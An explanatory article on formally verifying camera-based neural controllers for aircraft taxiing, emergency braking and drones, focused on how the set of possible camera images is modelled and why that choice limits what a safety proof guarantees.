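# Verifying neural controllers that act on camera images: the problem of modelling what the camera sees

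## A controller that steers from images, and how a proof about it works

A vision-based neural controller is a neural network, or a chain of several, that turns a camera image into a command such as a steering angle or a braking force. Engineers build such controllers for cars, drones and taxiing aircraft, and gain confidence in them mostly through trials on the road or in a simulator, which cover only the situations that happen to come up. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the vehicle, from any starting point in a stated range, never enters a forbidden situation. Researchers developed most of the methods for controllers that read a few exact numbers, such as measured distance and speed, and now reuse them for controllers that read camera images.

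### The closed loop

The state s is the short list of physical quantities that describes the vehicle, for instance its distance to an obstacle and its speed. The environment e is everything else that affects the picture, such as the light, the weather and the paint on the road. The camera P turns the two into an image, P(s, e). The controller C covers everything that turns this image into an action. It often begins with a network that estimates state quantities from the image, and this part is the perception head. Last come the dynamics f, the laws of motion, which give the state one time step later from the present state and the action. Together:

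next state = f(s, C(P(s, e)))

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) write the system in this form, with different letters, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. Each new state goes back into the right-hand side, so an action that moves the vehicle also changes the image the controller uses to choose its next action.

Much work on network verification leaves out this loop. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) defines open-loop verification as a check on the network alone: for every input in a given set, the output must stay out of an unsafe set. Such a check might establish that a perception head outputs between 28 and 32 metres for every image in a certain set. Proving that the car then stops in time requires analysing the whole loop over many steps.

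### Reachable sets and cells

The usual tool for that question is the reachable set. Everett (2021), in the tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control*, describes it as the set of all states the closed loop could enter in some stretch of time. In discrete steps, R₀ is the set of starting states and each later set follows from the one before it:

Rₖ₊₁ = { f(s, C(P(s, e))) : s in Rₖ, e in E }

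E is the set of environmental conditions that the proof must cover, and e may take a different value in E at every step. The system is safe over N steps if none of the sets R₀ to R_N contains an unsafe state. Some specifications also require the vehicle to reach a certain state, such as a standstill.

Computing these sets exactly is infeasible for most networks of useful size. A verifier instead computes an over-approximation, a simpler set that is certain to contain the true set but may be larger. This is often a box with a lower and an upper limit for each state quantity. If the box contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set, and the proof holds. If the box contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the vehicle may be unable to reach that state. Everett points out that feedback makes the over-approximation looser over time, because the network's outputs influence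 its inputs at the next step and the excess compounds.

A large starting set gives loose boxes from the first step. Verifiers therefore divide the starting states into cells, small boxes that they treat one at a time. In the scheme of Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, each cell ends with one of three verdicts:

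- A cell is *verified* if the over-approximation shows that every state in it is safe.
- It is *falsified* if simulation from sampled states in the cell turns up at least one trajectory that really does enter an unsafe state. The rest of the cell may be perfectly safe, but the whole cell counts as unsafe, so that the verified region never includes a dangerous start.
- It is *unresolved* if neither attempt succeeds. Either the bounds were too loose, or the cell holds a rare failure that the samples missed, and the verdict leaves open which.

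Smaller cells give tighter bounds, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With a hundred divisions per quantity, a state of two quantities needs 10,000 cells and a state of four needs 100 million. This growth makes a grid over the images themselves infeasible. Splitting each pixel's range in two would give 2¹²⁸ cells, a 39-digit number, for an image of only 128 pixels.

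### How a verifier bounds the output of a network

The dynamics are often a formula of one or two lines, and the network is the harder part of each step. A network verifier takes limits on every input and computes limits that the output must lie within. In the simplest networks, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

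Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, work through a toy example from collision avoidance. The inputs are the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the angle y of its approach, between 1 and 5. One neuron computes 2x + 3y and a second computes x + y. The output is a steering angle, equal to the first value minus the second, and it must not exceed 20.

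Interval bound propagation carries the limits through the network one neuron at a time. The first neuron lies between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11. Both are always positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. The output then lies between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22, which is too wide for a proof. The output can never actually reach 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only at x = 6, y = 5, and the second falls to 5 only at x = 4, y = 1. The range is too wide because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although both take the same two inputs.

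Linear bound propagation keeps that fact by carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers. The output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16, so the property holds. A cruder method that also works here is to split the range of y in half and run plain intervals on each half. This gives 2 to 16 and 6 to 20, so the output never exceeds 20.

This example is easy because neither neuron ever goes negative. A harder example keeps the same input ranges, but its first neuron computes −x + 3y + 6, which stays between 3 and 17, and its second computes z = x + y − 8, which runs from −3 to 3. The second neuron is *unstable*, meaning that its ReLU passes z through for some inputs and returns zero for others, so no single linear formula describes it. The verifier instead bounds the ReLU between two straight lines. For a neuron with limits l < 0 < u, *Neural Network Verification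 with PyRAT* (2024) gives the upper line a slope of u/(u − l), so the line here is (z + 3)/2. The lower line runs through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1, and a good verifier tunes that slope to get the best bound.

Suppose the output, again the first neuron minus the second, has to stay above 2.5. Plain intervals give a lower bound of only 3 − 3 = 0. Replacing the ReLU with the upper line gives a lower bound of −1.5x + 2.5y + 8.5, whose minimum is 2, at x = 6, y = 1. This bound is better but still too low to prove the requirement, even though the true minimum is 3.

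Branch and bound closes the gap by treating the two sides of the bend separately. Where z is negative, the second neuron gives zero and the output is −x + 3y + 6, which is at least 3. Where z is zero or more, the output is −2x + 2y + 14, which is at least 4 over the whole input box. Both bounds exceed 2.5, so the property holds. In the second case, x + y must also be at least 8, which excludes the corner x = 6, y = 1 and raises the bound from 4 to 6. Older tools needed slow linear-programming solvers to use such conditions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to build the conditions into fast bound propagation on graphics processors.

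In general, the verifier repeats this pattern. It bounds the problem, splits it on a neuron or an input range if the bound is too weak, sets aside the pieces it can prove, and splits the others again. It stops when it has proved every piece, finds a concrete input that breaks the property, or runs out of time. A verifier is *complete* if it would always reach one of the first two outcomes given unlimited time. The time needed can be very long because each split neuron can double the number of cases, so fifty splits can produce about 10¹⁵. Everett notes that the exact problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

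The recipe has still held up well. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that first place went to α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. The contest gives ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout and minus 150 for a wrong answer, which fairly reflects how much worse a false proof is than none. Rounding is one source of wrong answers that is hard to remove. The mathematics assumes exact numbers but the computer rounds them, so a result very close to the limit can come out wrong. Proofs in this field usually carry this small reservation. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, run their final sign tests in higher precision but do not claim soundness against rounding errors inside the software that computes their bounds.

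### Two test problems

Two small problems recur throughout the work on image-based controllers. The older one comes from Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, who took an existing controller for a taxiing aircraft and set out to prove that it stays on the runway. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolls at 5 metres per second through the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with a camera on its right wing. The state has two quantities: the crosstrack position p, which is the sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. The software crops each camera frame, turns it grey and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels. A network estimates p and θ from these 128 numbers, and a proportional law, which steers harder the larger the estimated errors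 are, sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74 × (estimated p) − 0.44 × (estimated θ)

The law gives sensible values with the angles in degrees. An aircraft 10 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead, if the network reads its position correctly, gets a steering angle of 7.4 degrees back towards the middle. In each time step of 0.05 seconds the motion follows

next p = p + 5 × 0.05 × sin θ

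next θ = θ + (5/5) × 0.05 × tan φ

where the fraction is the speed divided by the 5 metres between the front and rear wheels. The controller looks at a new image once a second and holds its steering angle in between, so in the example the aircraft turns by roughly 7.4 degrees and moves about 30 centimetres sideways before the next look.

Katz and colleagues require the aircraft to stay on the runway, which extends 10 metres either side of the centreline, and to end up near the middle. They divide positions from −11 to 11 metres and headings from −30 to 30 degrees into 128 by 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. In their runway test, they label each cell either guaranteed safe or "inconclusive". The inconclusive cells include both starts that really fail and starts for which the bounds were too loose to prove safety.

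Cai and colleagues added the second problem, emergency braking, to test their methods on larger images and more modern networks. A car approaches a stationary vehicle and must stop before hitting it. The state is the distance d in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The camera images come from the driving simulator CARLA and have 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 1,024 numbers in grey or 3,072 in colour. A perception head estimates the distance from the image. A second network, the braking policy, takes this estimate and the true speed and returns a braking command u between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). The policy has two hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons and was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Because the policy receives the true speed, an error in the image can affect only the distance estimate.

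The controller decides 20 times a second, and each decision moves the state by

next d = d − 0.05 × v

next v = v − 0.05 × (2.53 + 5.40 × u)

with constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model. The car thus slows by 2.53 m/s² with no braking at all and by 7.93 m/s² at full braking. The starting states cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, in a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A start is safe if the speed reaches zero before the distance does. For some starts no controller could manage that: from 30 metres per second even full braking takes about 57 metres. A falsified cell is therefore not always the network's fault.

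### One braking step

One cell covers distances d from 30 to 30.6 metres and speeds v from 15 to 15.3 metres per second. If a network verifier shows that the braking command u stays between 0.4 and 0.7 for every image the camera may deliver from this cell, the deceleration is between 2.53 + 5.40 × 0.4 = 4.69 and 2.53 + 5.40 × 0.7 = 6.31 m/s². After one step, the lowest possible speed is 15 − 0.05 × 6.31, about 14.68 m/s, for a car that starts at 15 and brakes hardest. The highest is 15.3 − 0.05 × 4.69, about 15.07 m/s, for a car that starts at 15.3 and brakes least. The distance falls to between 29.2 and 29.9 metres whatever the command, because braking affects the distance only from the following step on.

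These limits form the next box, which already includes states the car cannot reach. To reach the corner with the shortest distance and the lowest speed, the car would have to start at both 15.3 metres per second, to cover the most ground, and 15, to end up slowest. The two-neuron example lost precision in the same way.

If the images vary more, with low sun or rain, the verifier may be able to prove only that u lies between 0 and 1. The next speed then lies between about 14.60 and 15.17 metres per second, a spread of 0.57 instead of 0.38. The wider set of possible images has widened the set of actions, which has widened the set of states. Each step adds 0.27 metres per second (5.40 × 0.05) times the width of the command range to the spread in speed.

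These small differences add up. If the command ranges stay the same for one second, or 20 steps, the spread in speed grows to 1.9 metres per second in the first case and 5.7 in the second. The two cases end in different verdicts. A car that always brakes with at least 0.4 stops within about 25 metres from anywhere in this cell, short of the obstacle, so the cell is verified. The range from 0 to 1 also includes a car that never brakes, which would need at least 44 metres to stop. The computed boxes therefore run into the obstacle and the cell stays unresolved, even if the real controller would brake whatever image it received. The verdict depends on which images the verifier has to allow for, and nobody has an exact description of that set for a real camera.

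## Why the proof needs a model of what the camera can see

Every proof about a camera-based controller depends on a set of allowed images, and the reasons form a short argument:

1. A safety proof must hold for every image the camera could deliver in every state the vehicle could reach.
2. Nobody can write down that set of images in a form a verifier can use.
3. The proof therefore ranges over a substitute set, which comes from an observation model, a mathematical description of the observations the controller may receive in each state.
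4. The conclusion therefore holds for the real vehicle only as far as the substitute matches the real images.

The word "every" in the first step distinguishes a proof from a test. A controller that decides 20 times a second processes a million images in about 14 hours, so even a one-in-a-million image turns up soon. One bad image rarely matters, since a single wrong command changes the braking car's speed by at most 0.27 metres per second. But low sun or a wet road lasts for many steps, and the errors it causes may all be in the same direction.

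*Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the general form of the task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M satisfies the property P in environment E. The environment is on the left because it is an assumption. For the braking car, P is the requirement to stop in time, M consists of the controller and the dynamics, and E must include the camera and whatever may appear in front of it.

### No formula for the images

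Cai and colleagues give "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead" as an example of a specification that is hard to formalise. A person can judge, at least roughly, whether a picture belongs to this set, but a verifier needs a mathematical description, such as upper and lower limits on each pixel, or a formula or network that generates the images from inputs with known limits. The phrase provides no such description, and the images also depend on the make of the car, the weather and everything else on the road. The term P(s, e) in the closed-loop equation names these images without describing them. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* likewise finds no established method for modelling the range of real images mathematically.

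One shortcut, dividing the range of each pixel into cells as verifiers do with the state, produces too many boxes to check. The small taxiing image has 2¹²⁸ boxes, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need around 10²² years.

The grid would not work even with unlimited computing time, because the verifier must also know which boxes can occur in which states, and that is the description we were missing. If the verifier allows every box in every state, the controller may see an empty road while the car is two metres from the obstacle, and no controller that relies on its camera can be safe under that assumption. Most of the boxes contain no plausible picture. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) makes the same point about larger images, noting that not every array of 256 by 256 colour pixels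 is a valid photograph.

The other shortcut starts from recorded images and allows a little noise around each. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a noise ball of radius 0.02 contains every image whose pixels are all within 0.02 of the corresponding pixels in the recorded image. Verifiers handle such sets well because each set only limits the range of each input. Much of the research on network robustness uses them. Katz and colleagues mention earlier work that found sequences of noise that could steer the taxiing aircraft off the runway.

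But noise balls fit the variation in real images badly. Katz and colleagues object that the balls miss changes in lighting and skid marks. A shadow that darkens part of the runway from 0.8 to 0.4 puts the image far outside a ball of radius 0.02. A radius of 0.4 would include the shadowed image, but would also let every other pixel change by up to 0.4 independently of its neighbours. The ball would contain images in which a painted line has faded into the tarmac or a false one has appeared beside it, and many patterns of static that no working camera produces. The recorded images also cover only particular states. When the aircraft moves a few centimetres sideways, the edge of a painted line may cross into the next pixel and change it by much more than 0.02, so the balls may leave gaps between the recorded positions even if the runway itself doesn't change.

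### What a substitute has to do

Cai and colleagues replace their unusable specification with one about "all images that can be produced by a specific cGAN". A cGAN, or conditional generative adversarial network, is a trained image generator, which here takes the vehicle's state as an input. The new specification is precise, and a verifier can handle it because the generator is a neural network like the controller. Other researchers derive the images from the geometry of the scene, or bound the error of the perception head without modelling images. In each case, the proof applies to whatever replaces the real camera images. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

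How good a substitute is depends on two demands, and they need exact definitions. Let O(s) be the set of images the real camera can deliver in state s, and M(s) the set that the observation model allows there. The model is *faithful* if

- it covers what occurs: O(s) is contained in M(s) for every state s the vehicle could reach;
- it excludes what does not occur: M(s) contains few images outside O(s).

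If the equations of motion are right, coverage ensures that a proof about the model also holds for the vehicle. Both closed loops begin with the same set of states. Suppose that after k steps the model's reachable set contains every state the real vehicle could be in. In any such state s, the real camera delivers an image from O(s). This image also belongs to M(s), so the modelled loop can take the same action and arrive in the same next state. The model's reachable set therefore still contains the real vehicle after k + 1 steps, and the same argument applies to each later step. A single uncovered image may send the vehicle to a state outside the computed set, and from then on the computed sets are no longer guaranteed to contain it.

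Strictly, the argument only requires that every action a real image can trigger is also triggered by some modelled image in the same state. The model can leave out clouds if the controller's output does not depend on the sky. It can also include impossible images if the controller responds to them as it does to real ones. The same observation model may therefore be good enough for one controller and misleading for another.

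The second requirement is that the model be *tractable*, meaning that a verifier can obtain useful bounds through it over many steps without excessive computation. A tight bound on one step is not enough, because the overestimate compounds from step to step. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* points out that a controller that acts more often normally performs better, but existing methods can prove less about it, because the same stretch of time contains more steps and each adds its own error.

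### Why the two demands conflict

A toy example shows the conflict. A car drives at a steady 15 metres per second towards an obstacle. Its camera has ten pixels, and the shadow of a pole always darkens exactly one of them, though which one can change. The perception head's only error is that each dark pixel adds one metre to the estimated distance to the obstacle. The car brakes fully from the first image in which the estimated distance is at or below a threshold. Before braking, it travels 0.75 metres between images. With the braking constants of the emergency-braking problem, it needs 14.6 metres to stop.

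The simplest observation model leaves out the shadow. If the threshold is 15.5 metres, the car in the model starts to brake at least 14.75 metres from the obstacle and just stops in time, so the proof succeeds. With the shadow, the real car starts to brake at 14.5 metres or less and hits the obstacle every time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it doesn't apply to the real car because the model omits an image that the camera can see.

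A more cautious model lets each pixel be dark or bright independently. It covers the ten real shadow patterns but adds 1,014 that never occur. Suppose the threshold is 20 metres. The real car starts to brake at least 18.25 metres away and stops with more than three metres to spare. In the model, all ten pixels may be dark at once, which adds ten metres to the estimate. The modelled car may then start to brake less than ten metres from the obstacle, so the proof fails even though the controller is safe.

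A third model treats each of the shadow's ten possible positions as a separate case. It gives the right answer for both thresholds, but the verifier has to do ten times the work. If a skid mark and a patch of glare can each appear in ten positions as well, the verifier has to check 1,000 combinations for every cell at every step. Analysing two steps together, to lose less precision between them, raises that to a million. Practical verifiers bound whole ranges of conditions instead of listing cases, but tighter bounds still require splitting those ranges into more pieces.

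Excess images occurred in the taxiing work of Katz and colleagues. Their generator has two latents, extra inputs that account for differences between images taken in the same state. Each latent originally ranged from −1 to 1, but values near the ends often produced images with visible artefacts, so they narrowed the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. They report that this hardly worsened their measure of how well the generator covers the training images. They needed to check this because removing impossible images may remove real ones too.

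### The same problem outside the camera

The difficulty is older than camera-based proofs. Every formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property to prove, and *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists environment modelling first among its five challenges. In the field's classic successes, such as device drivers and the protocols that keep a computer's memory caches consistent, the boundary between system and environment is well defined. Engineers can model the environment as free to do anything that satisfies a few logical constraints. This allows more behaviour than can really occur, but usually does no harm.

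Seshia and colleagues expect this approach to fail for a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to define all the environment variables that matter, and a forgotten variable is like the missing shadow in the toy example. Even when the variables are known, a generous model is likely to produce so many spurious failures, like the ten dark pixels in that example, that the verification becomes useless.

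Seshia and colleagues propose looking for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for safety and that the system can check efficiently while it runs. Weaker assumptions let the proof cover more situations, but an assumption that is easy to check may have to be stronger. They wrote in general terms and had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases. For a camera, the natural assumption is that each incoming image belongs to the modelled set. The proof would still depend on that assumption, but if a monitor could test it, the car could switch to a backup controller when an image fell outside the set.

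### Is the verifier the real bottleneck?

Not everyone regards the observation model as the main problem. Cai and colleagues call scalability "the primary bottleneck", and their results made this a reasonable view. They had a generator for the braking problem but still could not finish the proof. They verified none of the 10,000 cells when they analysed one step at a time, 384 when they joined two steps into one large network, and 2,669 when they joined three. Joining more steps was impractical because the networks became too large, which left 3,868 cells unresolved.

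Akinwande and colleagues have since applied a better verifier to the same grey-scale generator and resolved every cell, verifying 6,536 and falsifying 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, but the result shows that the earlier gap came from the analysis. The generator has four latents to represent everything that may vary in the scene, and the proof lets each one vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. Even a verifier that resolves every cell cannot establish whether this range includes rain.

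The objection keeps some force for larger problems. On the colour version of the braking problem, Akinwande and colleagues found that the verification task built on the released generator, which has 3.86 million parameters, did not fit into the memory of an H100, a high-end graphics processor. They then trained a surrogate with 29,000 parameters and resolved more than 80 per cent of the cells. They also replaced the attention-based perception head with a convolutional one, which is easier to verify, so the result is not due to the smaller surrogate alone. Still, the size and structure of the observation model clearly affect what a verifier can do. Scalability is therefore partly a modelling problem, and a better verifier cannot make up for images that the model leaves out.

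### Is a simulator enough?

Photorealistic simulators can produce an image for any state, so one option is to skip the substitute and search the simulator for failures. Chakraborty and Bansal developed an efficient way to do this. Their method computes a *backward reachable tube*, the set of all starting states from which the vehicle enters a forbidden state within a given time. They tried it on the taxiing aircraft, adding distance along the runway as a third state variable.

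Chakraborty and Bansal first lay a grid of 101 points along each of the three quantities, about a million states in all. At each point they render one image, run the controller on it and store the resulting command. They then give each state a value, the smallest distance to the forbidden region along the path that starts there, counting distances inside the region as negative. They work backwards, computing each state's value from those of the states it leads to a moment later, so they don't have to simulate each path from start to finish. Starting states with a value of zero or less are unsafe. The work took about 6.5 hours, mostly for rendering images and running the network. They estimate that simulating a full path from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days.

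The search found failures that few people would have thought to test for. At one place on the runway, the network wrongly identified a side marking as the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking in the image with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied correctly. It also taxied correctly at night, when the marking was too dark to cause this error. Further along, darkness had the opposite effect, and the aircraft left the runway because the network could not detect the real centreline. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find the marking failure once. In a second test, an indoor robot drove into a wall, and changing the wall's colour in the image corrected the network's output.

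A proof that uses an image generator can also miss failures like the one caused by the misleading marking. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on a 200-metre stretch that begins about 300 metres down the same runway, while Chakraborty and Bansal searched the stretch from 100 to 250 metres. If both measure from the same point, the marking does not appear in the generator's training images, and a proof based on that generator does not cover it.

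In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) widened the search to morning, evening and night, each under clear and overcast skies. They replaced the grid of values with a neural network trained to satisfy the same backward equation. This took about 15 hours with about a million samples, compared with an estimated 70 days for simulating every path. Clouds made little difference, probably because the controller's preprocessing averages out most of the difference in colour.

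These results do not prove safety, because the commands are known only at the sampled states. On the first grid, neighbouring points lie 22 centimetres apart across the runway and 1.5 metres apart along it, and nothing limits what the controller may do between them. The later study covers six combinations of light and cloud, but leaves out fog and the dusk between evening and night. Its value network also adds approximation error. Chakraborty and Bansal describe their tube as an approximation from samples "in place of a rigorous model" of the sensor. A failure found by the search is solid evidence, since anyone with the simulator can replay it and look at the images. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence, because a rare one may lie between the samples.

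A statistical guarantee also requires an assumption about images. Chakraborty and colleagues used the failures they found to train a detector that triggers a backup controller when an image looks dangerous. They can set its alarm threshold to catch, say, at least 95 per cent of dangerous images. That figure holds only if new images come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, and an unfamiliar runway or the first snow of the year may violate this assumption.

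Chakraborty and colleagues also fairly object that the reduced models which make proofs possible often rest on simplifying assumptions that may not match the original system. Their simulator is also a substitute for the camera, though usually a more detailed one, and they query it as a black box. A verifier has to analyse how the image is produced, so it needs a description of the image simple enough to bound. For a scene made of a few flat surfaces and painted lines, the geometry of the camera can supply one.

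## Camera models built from geometry

A camera forms an image by projecting light from each visible point in a straight line through the lens onto one spot of the sensor. Anyone who knows the shapes and colours in the scene can therefore calculate the image from the camera's position and direction, without training data. They can also bound all the images from a range of positions.

### From metres to pixel ranges

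The pinhole model treats the lens as a single point. If a point of the scene lies Z metres in front of the camera, X metres to the side and Y metres up or down, it appears in the image at

u = f × X / Z

v = f × Y / Z

Here u and v are measured in pixels from the centre of the image, and f is the focal length, the distance between the pinhole and the sensor, expressed in pixels. Dividing by Z makes distant objects look smaller. To find X, Y and Z, one subtracts the camera's position from the point's position and rotates the result to match the camera's direction. The vehicle's state therefore determines where each point of the scene appears in the image.

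For example, an aircraft approaches a runway 30 metres wide with a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels. If the near end of the runway is between 990 and 1,010 metres away, its width in the image lies between 1,000 × 30 / 1,010 = 29.7 pixels and 1,000 × 30 / 990 = 30.3 pixels. If the aircraft is exactly on the centreline, each edge of the runway at that end appears between 14.85 and 15.15 pixels from the centre of the image.

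These limits give an *interval image*, which has a lower and an upper value for each pixel. Suppose the runway has brightness 0.3, the grass has brightness 0.7, and each pixel records the average over its area. In the row that shows the near end, the pixel between 15 and 16 to the right of the centre is at most 15 per cent runway, so its value lies between 0.64 and 0.70. The pixel between 14 and 15 is at least 85 per cent runway, so its value lies between 0.30 and 0.36. The left edge mirrors the right. In every other pixel of the row, the lower and upper values are equal. A noise ball wide enough to cover these changes would let every pixel in the row vary.

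The interval image includes every picture the modelled camera can produce from these states, but it also includes pictures that no position produces. If the aircraft may be up to 2 metres to either side of the centreline, each edge lies between 12.9 and 17.2 pixels from the image centre. Moving sideways shifts both edges in the same direction, but the interval image also allows both to move outwards or both inwards, so the runway may appear anywhere from 25.7 to 34.3 pixels wide. A perception head that estimates distance from this width could output any value from 874 to 1,165 metres.

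The two-neuron example lost precision for the same reason, and linear bounds help here too. If the verifier expresses each pixel's bounds as linear functions of the aircraft's position, it can account for the edges moving together.

### Laser scanners: readings that change at a constant rate

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) used a sensor that avoids the division by Z. Their robot moves across a flat floor among obstacles with straight sides. A LiDAR, or laser scanner, measures the distance to the nearest surface in N evenly spaced directions. The controller receives each measurement as a pair of coordinates, so the "image" is 2N numbers.

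The reading from a beam pointing east at a flat wall falls by one metre for every metre the robot moves east. If the robot moves in another direction, the rate can depend on the wall's slant, but it stays constant until the beam passes a corner and hits a different surface. Sun and colleagues therefore draw a line from every corner back along every beam direction until it meets an obstacle. These lines divide the floor into regions in which each beam always hits the same wall, so within each region the LiDAR image is an exact linear function of the robot's position.

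The controller is a ReLU network and the equations of motion are linear, so the whole loop is piecewise linear within a region. For each pair of regions, a solver checks whether the robot could get from one to the other in a single step. It tries a combination of active neurons, checks whether any position in the starting region is consistent with it, and uses each contradiction to rule out similar combinations. If the state also includes quantities such as speed, the method divides those into small ranges as well. The result is a finite map of possible moves. Working backwards from the obstacles, the method removes every region from which some chain of moves leads to a collision. Sun and colleagues prove that a robot starting in any remaining region never collides, however many steps it takes.

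The program computed the geometry quickly, producing 142,487 regions in 87 seconds for 12 corners and 298 beams. Analysing the network was much slower. Finding all the possible patterns of active neurons in a single region took the solver 43 seconds for a network with 102 neurons and one hidden layer, but three and a half hours for one with 62 neurons and three hidden layers. Sun and colleagues timed the stages separately and did not report a finished safe set for any robot. They also assumed that the scanner never turns and that its readings contain no noise.

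### Turning the camera into network layers

The division by Z makes a camera's image harder to describe this way, because a ReLU network computes only piecewise linear functions and cannot reproduce the division exactly. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) avoids this problem by describing an aircraft's state with the image positions of the two ends of a runway line instead of its altitude and distance in metres. These positions give four numbers, ζ₁ to ζ₄, and the paper adds a fifth, ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, to keep the later formulas linear. The division then takes place outside the network, in the conversion from metres to these numbers.

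The last step is to draw the line by lighting up each pixel that has a side the line crosses. Two segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, which can be checked from the signs of linear expressions in the five numbers. ReLUs can compare these signs, because two numbers a and b have the same sign if |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Santa Cruz and Shoukry need 68 neurons per pixel for each runway line, or 17,408 per line for an image of 16 by 16 pixels. They set all the weights by hand and attach these layers to the front of the controller. A standard network verifier can then take in a range of aircraft positions and return limits on the command.

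Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that these layers produce the same images as the pinhole camera. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously, but a black-and-white pixel jumps from 0 to 1, so an exact match also requires a threshold at the end, which the published construction doesn't include.

Their test scene is a runway 40 metres wide and 3,000 metres long, drawn as two lines in a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. The aircraft flies straight towards it at 25 metres per second, and the controller, which has two layers of 128 neurons, adjusts the rate of pitch ten times a second. The proof has two parts:

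- Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the new state space into 16³ = 4,096 cubes and build a map of possible moves between them. The map allows the command anywhere in a cube to differ from the command at its centre by up to μ. They raised μ step by step and found that the largest tolerance compatible with the safety requirement was 1.1. Each value took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds.
- A network verifier then checks, cube by cube, that the real controller stays within this tolerance. That took 76 seconds per cube on average.

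Santa Cruz and Shoukry conclude that the controller is safe. They report times for 100 random cubes and for cubes 1 to 500; at the same rate, all 4,096 would take about 86 hours. They check a modest requirement, that the aircraft avoid a single unsafe combination of distance, altitude and pitch over 20 steps, which is two seconds or 50 metres of flight. Larger images would be a problem because each runway line would need 1.1 million neurons at 128 by 128 pixels.

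Santa Cruz and Shoukry also argue for geometric models in general. They object that researchers have tested learned models of perception, including the image generator of Katz and colleagues, only on samples, so nothing guarantees that these models match the camera. They propose to keep training controllers from data but to verify them with physical models. This is a good argument where it concerns the projection, but nobody has shown that two thin lines match what a camera records on a real approach, so their own model also needs evidence that it matches the camera.

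### Grouping positions that give the same image

Digital images change in jumps, so a camera can often move slightly without changing any pixel. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use this fact to build a verifier. They define an *image-invariant region* as a set of camera positions from which the image is identical. The controller gives the same command throughout such a region, so the verifier can run the network once per region and needs no bounds on the network.

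The scene consists of coloured triangles. The rendering procedure discards triangles outside the field of view, trims those that are partly inside, and divides by depth. It then assigns each corner to the pixel it falls in and fills in the triangle between those pixels. Where triangles overlap, the nearest one sets the colour. The image therefore depends only on which pixel each corner falls in. For a corner with sideways coordinate x₀ and depth coordinate z₀, seen from a camera at (x, z), the horizontal condition for falling in pixel column a is

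a ≤ f × (x₀ − x) / (z − z₀) < a + 1

Multiplying by the depth z − z₀ turns this into two linear inequalities in the camera's position. Together, the inequalities for all the corners define a region with flat sides, which standard geometry software can handle. In the runway example, both edges cross a pixel border at 1,000 metres. Under this drawing rule, all distances from 990 to 1,000 metres give the same image, and all distances beyond 1,000 metres, up to 1,010, give a second one.

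The verifier picks a position in the starting region, computes its image and its invariant region, removes that region and repeats until it has covered the whole starting region. It then moves each invariant region according to its command and divides the result in the same way. Habeeb and colleagues prove that this procedure always reaches the correct verdict if the vehicle keeps making progress towards its target. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. A second version merges regions that lead to the same command into one larger shape. If that shape hits an obstacle, the verifier traces the path backwards to check whether the collision can really happen.

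Habeeb and colleagues tested both versions on a simplified model of a road-following drone with colour images of 49 by 49 pixels. A five-layer network steers the drone left, right or straight ahead. The scenes, each made of 16 to 286 triangles, show a road and tree-like obstacles. The drone starts somewhere in a one-centimetre cube and must reach a plane 9.5 metres ahead. The exact version proved safety in two scenes within its 30-minute limit. The merging version proved safety in 11 of 17 scenes, taking between 3 and 40 minutes each, and found real collisions in the other six. In one of the 11, the proof succeeded only after the researchers cut the starting region to a quarter of its volume.

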